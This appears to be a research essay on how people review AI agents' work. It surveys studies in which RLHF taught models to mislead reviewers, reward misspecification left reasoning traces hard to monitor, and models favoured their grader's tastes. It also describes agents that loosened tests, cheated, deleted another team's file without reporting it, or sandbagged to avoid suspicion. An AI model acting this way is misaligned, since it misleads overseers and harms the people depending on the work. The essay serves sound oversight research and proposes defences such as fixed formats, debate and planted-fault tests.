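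After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their incorrect programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. Students who couldn't follow a program relied on a few simple tests, which the program often passed. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the reviewer wrote.

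### How much the critics explain

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they agree that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but argue that flaws in the set-up probably inflated the results.

On the question task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received less than a tenth of that during training. For 86–88% of the questions, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage at all. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct arguments over merely convincing ones. When the critics repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

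The critics then corrected these problems and reran the version with general preferences on a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. This is strong evidence that the original result does not hold for a model that can read the passage. But the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they didn't measure whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

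They also go too far in blaming the missing text for all of the reward hacking in that set-up. When they gave the newer model the shortened passages, it learned little, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So some of the difference must come from the newer model or from other changes, such as asking it to reason before answering.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers often can't check everything either. That fairly describes many reviewers, including those who oversee very long agent runs, but it is a weaker defence of withholding the passage from the model. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

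The result for programs is harder to dismiss. The critics point out that the model received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems and could write at most 384 tokens. That limit, rather than an incentive to please reviewers, may have made the programs denser and less readable. But it doesn't explain why faulty programs passed the students' tests so often. A more likely explanation is the reward, which depended only on the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose it because it resembled human judgement. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between people.

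When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The experiments therefore show what can happen when convincing, incorrect work earns the same reward as correct work, but not how often this happens in the training of current models, which are far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models in the study.

### Traces that leave out what training rewarded

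Flawed rewards can also make a reasoning trace less useful to a reviewer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), three models trained on tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions:

| Instruction | What the reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Write an answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two equally good answers | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini |
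| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all |

After training, the models followed the flawed reward instead of the instruction in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for models trained with correct rewards. An AI monitor that read the instruction and the trace, but not the final output, flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model followed the flawed reward.

In the word-limit task, traces were mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long. In some programming runs, the trace shrank to a short phrase such as "Output code". A more capable monitor did only slightly better, because many traces contained nothing for it to find.

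The rewards applied only to the outputs, so the models could score well without concealing anything in their traces. A simpler explanation than concealment is that the models kept discussing the instruction in their traces, as they had before training, while their outputs changed. The contradiction between instruction and reward was artificial, but it was not the whole cause of the monitor's poor performance, which was about as poor on average when Yan and Hewitt left the word limit out of the instruction.

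They did not test human reviewers, and someone who saw the answer could easily notice it was too long. The danger is greater when the output is hard to check. If the payment agent's trace had discussed only how to calculate refunds correctly, a reviewer might have taken it as evidence that the agent had done so.

### Following the grader's taste

The closest evidence on whether a model chooses its presentation to win approval concerns code style. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, from four stages of its training, to see whether the model would do what its grader (the automatic process that scores its work) favored when other people wanted something different.

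For each test, they made two copies of the model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to what a program does. A model that follows the grader will use double marks more often after reading the first set, so the researchers compared

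gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The researchers used a version of this measure based on odds for their main results because it works better when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. They also tested two ways of building lists and two ways of handling errors.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages of training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear in short programming tasks but weaker and less certain in others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

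Another test involved honesty instead of style. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though using it would let the model finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
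|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training a model to game tests had a similar effect on style. When the models chose between two ways of building lists, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results show that a model's presentation can depend on what it believes its grader prefers. But the grader was an automatic process, not a human reviewer, and the style choices didn't hide any faults. The researchers also had to implant the beliefs. The results don't show that a model would work out for itself that reviewers miss loosened tests in flowcharts, and then use flowcharts when it had loosened one.

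Højmark and colleagues cite a closer case, Anthropic's report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It changed the work itself and not just the format, but it did so with a possible reviewer in mind.

None of the experiments described here let a model choose freely between formats such as a diff and a flowchart and then measured whether its choice depended on what the reviewer would approve. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tests models in the sender's role from Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, but the models try to change people's opinions rather than report on their own work.

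### Habit as a simpler explanation

A sceptic could explain most of what agents do in everyday use without supposing that they seek approval. Models learn from human writing, and people tend to report what they achieved and leave out awkward details. Users may also prefer short reports. A model that had learned to leave out awkward details and keep its reports short would produce reports much like the payment agent's.

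The studies of everyday use don't rule this out. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents' reports were only slightly less complete when developers later changed or removed the code. If agents were hiding bad work, we might expect a larger difference, although later changes are a poor measure of whether the work was faulty.

A preference for brevity is not a complete explanation either, since Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer longer answers. But people may want full answers to their questions and only brief reports on tasks they have delegated. Neither brevity nor imitation explains o3's results well, because the paired documents differed in who preferred which style, and the model changed its style accordingly.

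Comparing reports on faulty and sound runs may help tell deliberate steering from habit. Under the persuasion model, an assistant that steers the verdict reports the two differently, while one that uses short reports or flowcharts out of habit uses them for both. Either can lead a reviewer to miss a loosened test. If the flowcharts were only a habit, asking for diffs would show the reviewer the loosened test, but an assistant steering toward approval would still have an incentive to make the diff look harmless.

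## Adding a second view and fixing the format in advance

If an agent can win approval by choosing whether to show a diff or a flowchart, the simplest remedy is to fix the format in advance. A team can also give the reviewer material that the agent did not write, train the agent to produce work that is easier to check, or ask the reviewer for a judgement before showing them the agent's account. Some of these measures give reviewers new evidence, and others help them notice evidence they already had.

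### Fixing the format before the run

Suppose a team decides, before any run starts, that every run will reach the reviewer in the same format. To see why this blocks steering, consider what a reviewer can learn from the format itself:

odds of a sound run after seeing the format = odds before × P(format | sound) / P(format | faulty)

In the persuasion example, the assistant used a flowchart for every sound run and for two thirds of the faulty ones. A flowchart was therefore 1 / (2/3), or 1.5, times as likely for a sound run as for a faulty one. Seeing one raised the odds that the run was sound from 40/60 to 1, just enough for approval. When every run is shown in the same format, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1. The reviewer then learns nothing about the outcome from the choice of format, and the assistant can't use that choice to conceal a bad one.

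A flowchart for every run would also have a ratio of 1, but it would leave out the loosened test every time. The fixed format therefore needs a place for the evidence. For the payment agent, a template could include the line "Tests edited after a failure". If software fills it in from the log, entry 33 will appear there. If the agent fills it in, it could still falsely write "none", but anyone could check that against the log, so it would be easier to catch than an omission. The requirements checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested works in a similar way when someone writes the requirements before the run.

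A template mainly helps prevent missing facts, and only those its designer thought to ask for. It also adds lines to routine jobs where they don't apply. The argument for using one is based more on the persuasion model than on experiments with reviewers.

Even with a template, the assistant chooses the wording, the emphasis and often the length, and length alone can sway a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

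### Linking each claim to the log

Separate software can build a view of the run from the log and connect each of the agent's claims to the actions behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that works in three steps:

1. Ordinary code copies the transcript of a session and splits it into records, such as messages, commands and their results.
2. A language model groups related records into units of work, and groups those into phases such as inspecting, editing and checking.
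3. The model adds labelled links. For example, a command "produces" a file, a test "checks" a change, and a result "supports" a claim.

A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records. In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and reported a passing test run. By following the links, the reviewer could also see what each test covered. The first tests covered the function's normal behaviour, and the agent later added handling for missing points, with a separate test.

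The first step is repeatable, but the model can make mistakes in the other two. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so their tool keeps the original records available. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions but did not test whether it helps people find faults.

Simple rules can match some claims to log entries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched a claim that named a file or command to the first log entry containing that name. They reversed the rule for claims such as "I did not change the settings file", counting them as supported if no entry touched the file. Rules like these settled 45% of claims, and a language model judged nearly all the rest.

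Both methods can go wrong. The first rule, taken literally, would link the claim "I edited test_refunds.py" to entry 32 of the payment run, where the agent only read the file. The researchers' hand check showed that the language model accepted too many claims. *TRACER* (2026) describes another problem, which is that some links point to sources the model did not rely on. One sign of this is that the claim stays the same when someone removes the source.

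The most encouraging test with human readers comes from Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*. They planted errors in a research paper based on an AI agent's work, so that it misrepresented the agent's code or log. Eight people each had an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record of the research and an AI auditor that could search it and answer questions.

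| Result | Paper and code | With record and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |

This difference is very large, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only four people. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference came from the record and how much from the auditor. The 19 unmatched findings in the second group could be false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted. The auditor did raise some false alarms, since one participant got it to withdraw an objection by pointing to a figure.

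A companion test suggests that the agent's record matters a great deal, at least to an AI reader. An AI auditor had to pick out the 25 altered claims in a list of 50. Its F1 score, which reflects both how many altered claims it caught and how many sound ones it wrongly flagged, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report.

AI auditors did worse with the records of two other research agents, where the evidence was harder to find. In one case, the altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the record contained the evidence.

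A reviewer who follows links from an agent's claims can't find the loosened test this way, because the payment agent never mentioned it, but can find claims that lack support. Zhang and colleagues, who built the tool that reopens an agent's web pages, describe an agent that answered a question about a bar from memory. Their tool would have no pages to show for that answer, so the reviewer could see that the agent had not looked it up.

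Links can also make reviewers overconfident. People who used the live pages rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for those who had ordinary source links, but their accuracy was not significantly better. Some checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can show a reviewer the evidence it found without showing its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who fact-checked sentences written by the AI model Gemini. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output.

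The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its own verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so people had a reason to think for themselves. The table shows how often they judged the sentences correctly:

| Shown to the fact-checker | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
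| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |

Only the search results and quotes significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the figures in the first row imply an unassisted average of about 67%. A verdict with reasoning or a confidence score helped people when it was right and misled them when it was wrong, while a verdict alone did no significant harm.

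The quotes probably helped because they remained useful when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. They supplied facts that the sentence lacked and showed the reader the relevant passage. The software also guaranteed that each quote came from the web page. However, the quotes also reduced how much people benefited when the assistant was right.

In the experiment, the assistant's reasoning still misled people even though the assistant wrote in a fixed template and a program discarded any output that broke the template. The assistant also chose which quotes to show, so it could in principle steer readers by leaving out a conflicting source.

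The benefit did not last into a later round, when the pool of fact-checkers had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer measurably affected accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no assistance.

Access to evidence does not always make people more critical either. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

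### Critics and debates

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early success, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them, which provided known faults to test for. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

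CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When contractors started from its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This fits the later finding by Tufano and colleagues that developers who start from an AI's comments search less of the code themselves. An AI critic can therefore point out a bug that reviewers hadn't noticed while making them less likely to find the bugs it missed.

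In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a story, but debate did better in later experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

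Four recent experiments gave people both sides of a question. Two compared debate with a single adviser that argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments. In the third, the other study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, half of them after reading the model's arguments for both answers. The fourth was a further condition in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

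| Topic | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison group | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Law, medicine and language | Chat without the two arguments | 69% | 73% |
| Fact-checking | No assistance | 69.3% | No significant change |

Debate looks best when compared with a single adviser, but that comparison favors it. In the science experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicted it, so hearing the other side should help. That doesn't make two arguments better than good evidence, and in the fact-checking study they were significantly worse than search results and quotes.

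On the science questions, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. But they began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may have been a return towards chance. The percentages imply 92 participants, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 68% for the final figure. Because that range includes 50%, debate may have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

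In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the model's direct answer was wrong for one of the four questions each person saw. On those questions, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not, which is more hopeful for reviewers who mainly want to catch faults. The small experiment by Palod and colleagues pointed in the same direction, with arguments for and against an answer producing the highest catch rate. Over all the questions in the Recchia study, however, the arguments gave no significant benefit, and people using the chatbot were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's direct answers.

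Debate also gives judges more to read. In the science experiment, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge might have to read 600 words per question. Replacing the human judge with an AI would save that time, but the results varied by model. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

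### Training models to write checkable work

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, instead of adding a critic during review. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether its solutions were correct.

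The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so tricks that had worked before became less effective. In the training that Wen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the reward model did not learn from the misleading answers it had approved.

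The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, which suggests that writing for a small model can also help human readers. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Because the same training also produced better-hidden errors, its safety depends on the finished model staying in the helpful role.

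The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". A developer could avoid some of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for a reader, but the rewrite might leave out or change something important.

Kenton and colleagues developed a related method, with a critic in place of a verifier that keeps learning. One model wrote a solution, the critic argued that it was wrong, and a weaker judge that never changed voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The writer's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers compared this with the same training without a critic:

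| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Without the critic, the writer soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the writer kept its gains. This stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

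The method depends on preventing the critic from winning with false objections, which the critic learned to do in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that Kenton and colleagues discuss. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment was a model, so it remains unclear whether the training would make work easier for people to check. Arguments over mathematics may also be easier to settle than an argument over whether a refund test can reasonably allow a one-cent difference.

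### Judging before seeing the AI's account

A reviewer can also record a judgement before reading the agent's self-report. In the payment case, the shop's reviewer might first write "refunds must match the fees charged". This gives the reviewer something to look for that is not in the report, though it adds no evidence about the run.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers tried three ways to make people think before accepting a suggestion. They asked people to decide before seeing it and let them revise afterwards, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary displays with explanations did. But people gave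 the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the method may help least with reviewers who are most inclined to skim.

A first judgement gives little protection if the reviewer has no good basis for it. In the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone had to answer before talking to the model, and these first answers were right only 55% of the time. After the conversation, the average probability people gave to the model's direct answer rose from 53% to 81%. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, and still by about 2.2 when it was wrong. No comparison group skipped the first answer, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted the model even more without it.

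Recording a judgement first also lets a team see how the AI changed it. *EduPanel* (2026) had 12 experts score each teaching video on ten measures without help. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons and decided whether to revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors. The experts' first scores provided a standard that the AI had not influenced.

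This design required the experts to score everything twice. A software team could limit the extra work by asking reviewers to write one line about what they expect before routine reviews, and to give a full independent verdict only when a missed fault would have serious consequences.

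## Choosing and testing a review format

Most of the experiments described so far used small groups and tasks unlike any one team's work, so a team can't safely adopt the format that did best in them. But it can compare formats in a similar way on its own agent's runs. The payment shop, for example, might compare a plain diff with a diff plus a list of tests that the agent edited after a failure.

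### Listing the faults

The team should first list the faults it most wants to catch, including omissions and false claims of success. Its own past incidents are the best source, and published ones can supplement them. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases involving both overreach and deception by the agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

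For each fault, the team should write down the telling fact, meaning the evidence that would establish it, and check whether each format can contain that fact:

| Fault | Telling fact | Self-report | Diff | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loosens a test to make it pass | An edit to the test between a failure and a pass | Only if the agent mentions it | Shows the edit but not the failure | Yes |
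| The agent reports a test run that never happened | The absence of any test run | No | No | Yes |
| The agent deletes another team's file | The delete command | Only if the agent mentions it | Not if the file is outside the project | Yes |
| The agent breaks a program it never opened | Code in the unchanged program | No | No | No |

The last row is the invoice program that still divided the fee by 100, which no choice among these formats would reveal.

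Someone who already knows about each fault can do this check without an experiment, by trying to point to the evidence for it in the display. If they can do so for only 12 of 20 faults, no reviewer will be able to establish more than 60% of the faults from that display, so the team should change the display before testing it with reviewers.

### Collecting runs and planting faults

The test needs real runs by the agent, some sound and some faulty, and labelling them correctly takes work. NIST, the US standards institute, used a transcript-review tool to look for cheating in old test runs, and people then confirmed each case it reported. NIST warns that the tool may still have missed some. Such misses distort the test, because a reviewer who spots an unlabelled fault is counted as raising a false alarm. If 10% of the supposedly sound runs are faulty and reviewers flag 60% of those, an actual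 false alarm rate of 15% will be measured as 19.5%.

Real faults may be too few for a test, so the team will probably have to plant some. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, and the same method would suit human reviewers. Each brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier quarter, one from another company or one with two digits swapped. The correct figures were in the companies' published accounts, so a program could score every brief exactly.

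A fault planted in an agent's run has to be consistent across the whole record. If someone edits only the diff, reviewers may notice that it doesn't match the log and never consider the fault itself. It is safer to restart a real run just before the critical step, make the faulty change, rerun the tests and generate every format from the new log.

### Assigning runs and formats

Suppose the shop has 40 runs, 20 of them faulty, and ten reviewers. It divides the runs into two sets, each with ten faulty runs, and divides the reviewers into two groups at random:

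| | First set of runs | Second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Plain diff | Diff with list of edited tests |
| Group B | Diff with list of edited tests | Plain diff |

Each format then receives 100 judgements of faulty runs and 100 of sound ones. Every run appears in both formats, so neither gets the easier faults, but no reviewer sees the same run twice. Reviewers improve with practice, so half of each group should start with the plain diff and half with the other format.

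For each run, the reviewer should give a verdict, say where the fault is and rate their confidence, while software records the time. Asking for the location separates real catches from lucky guesses. The team should also decide in advance how to score answers such as "not enough information". More elaborate measurements are probably unnecessary. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements and heart rates, and neither reliably showed whether someone had dealt with a hidden defect.

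### How many judgements a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real difference or produce a large one by chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the catch rates that the team wants to be able to tell apart. The number of judgements of faulty runs needed for each format is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For catch rates of 40% and 60%,

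n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 95

A slightly different version of the formula gives 97, so 95 to 100 is a reasonable target. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. Telling 40% from 50%, for example, would take about 385 judgements per format.

Judgements of sound runs don't count towards these totals, but the team needs them to measure false alarms. It would need about 250 per format to tell a false alarm rate of 15% from one of 25%. The shop's test could therefore detect a large gain in catches but might miss a substantial rise in false alarms.

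The same reasoning applies to published results. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared short displays of an agent's run, people caught 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%) with a flowchart and 15 of 23 (65%) with a checklist. Over both displays, they caught 24 of 46, or 52.2%. If the displays were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.522 × 0.478 × (1/23 + 1/23)) = 0.147

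The observed difference of 26.1 percentage points is 1.77 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance (p = 0.08), and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 54 points. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, so this test could neither establish that the checklist was better nor rule it out.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the judgements as independent when the same 12 people made them. A careful person tends to catch many faults and a careless one few, so ten judgements by one reviewer tell the team less than single judgements by ten reviewers. If each reviewer uses only one format, a common correction is to multiply the sample size by

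1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of faulty runs per reviewer and r is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the 95 judgements become about 180. The shop's design avoids much of this cost because everyone uses both formats, so differences in general carefulness largely cancel out.

Faults vary, just as people do. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some hidden defects were far harder to catch than others, which a pilot study had not revealed. A team will therefore learn more from using twenty different faults than from showing two faults ten times as often.

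### What a flag is worth

Once the team knows a format's catch rate and false alarm rate, it can work out how often a reviewer's flag will be right. That also depends on how common faults are:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × share faulty) / (catch rate × share faulty + false alarm rate × share sound)

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faulty runs and flag 15% of sound ones. If half of all runs are faulty, 1,000 runs produce 300 correct flags and 75 false alarms, so a flag is right 80% of the time. If 1% of runs are faulty, 1,000 runs produce 6 correct flags and about 149 false alarms, so a flag is right about 4% of the time.

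Both situations occur with current AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models receives a score that averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal. With the same reviewers and the same format, the results would be very different:

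| Share of runs that are faulty | Runs flagged, of 1,000 | Flags that are right | Accepted runs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 154 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 155 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 375 | 80% | 32% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 433 | 87% | 44% |

With the first model, most flags are false alarms, so someone should check them before sending work back. With the last model, most flags are right, but nearly half of the accepted runs are also faulty. A team using the last model should look for a better one before trying to improve the review format.

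The best format can also depend on how common faults are. Suppose that with a second format, reviewers catch 75% of faulty runs but flag 30% of sound ones, with both rates 15 percentage points higher than with the first. If half the runs are faulty, switching to the second format adds one false alarm for each extra fault caught. If 1% are faulty, it adds 99, so switching is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 99 times as bad as investigating a false alarm.

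The published rates are only a starting point because they are uncertain and cover cheating but not honest mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, between 5% and 25% of flags would be correct.

Rates also depend on what researchers count and what they tell the agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed, or about 15% of all runs, since 41.5% passed. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, the paper's measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. If the proportion of faulty runs in a reviewer's workload fell by the same amount, the share of the reviewer's flags that were correct would fall from 66% to 27%. A team should therefore estimate the rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of its own runs, and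 do so again when it changes the model or the instructions.

### When faults are rare

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers work differently when faults are rare, although the table assumes they don't. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the searches and 30% when they appeared in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

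*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity did not measurably change. The data did not show that this shift was smaller among radiologists and airport security officers than among novices. It was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate.

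In the example above, the catch rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 15% give a d' of 1.29. Suppose the reviewers raise their threshold by half a standard deviation because faults are rare. Their d' stays the same, but they now catch 40% of faulty runs instead of 60%, and flag 6% of sound ones instead of 15%. If one run in a hundred is faulty, the share of their flags that are correct rises only from 4% to 6%.

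Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it, a majority usually misses it too. A team could instead investigate any run that at least one reviewer flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

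Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found something similar on a commercial platform where people label medical images. They raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback, and kept it at 20% in the images that needed labels. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and would let a software team decide afterwards how high the probability must be for them to investigate a run.

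Practice runs in which faults are frequent may therefore help before a session of routine reviews, but they mostly seem to make people more willing to flag something. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Nobody in these experiments read an agent's log or code, and a search that takes seconds may differ from a review that takes several minutes. Still, it would be unwise to expect a catch rate measured with 50% faulty runs to hold when faults are rare.

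Testing at the true fault rate usually takes too long. If 1% of runs are faulty, the team needs 9,500 reviews per format to collect 95 judgements of faulty runs. At five minutes each, that is about 790 hours, compared with 16 hours when half the runs are faulty. A faster plan is to choose the format in a test with many faults, comparing d' as well as the catch rate, and then occasionally plant a fault in everyday work. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced one permission request per session with a dangerous command. If reviewers caught 18 of 30 planted faults, the team could estimate the everyday catch rate at between about 42% and 78%. The team must remove each planted fault before the work goes into use.

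### How a test can mislead

Several of the experiments already described found that reviewers' preferences and confidence are poor guides to their accuracy. In the coding experiment, learning their results did not make programmers' confidence significantly more accurate in the second half. A team can check both in its own data by seeing whether the preferred format also has the higher d' and whether confidence is clearly higher after right verdicts than after wrong ones.

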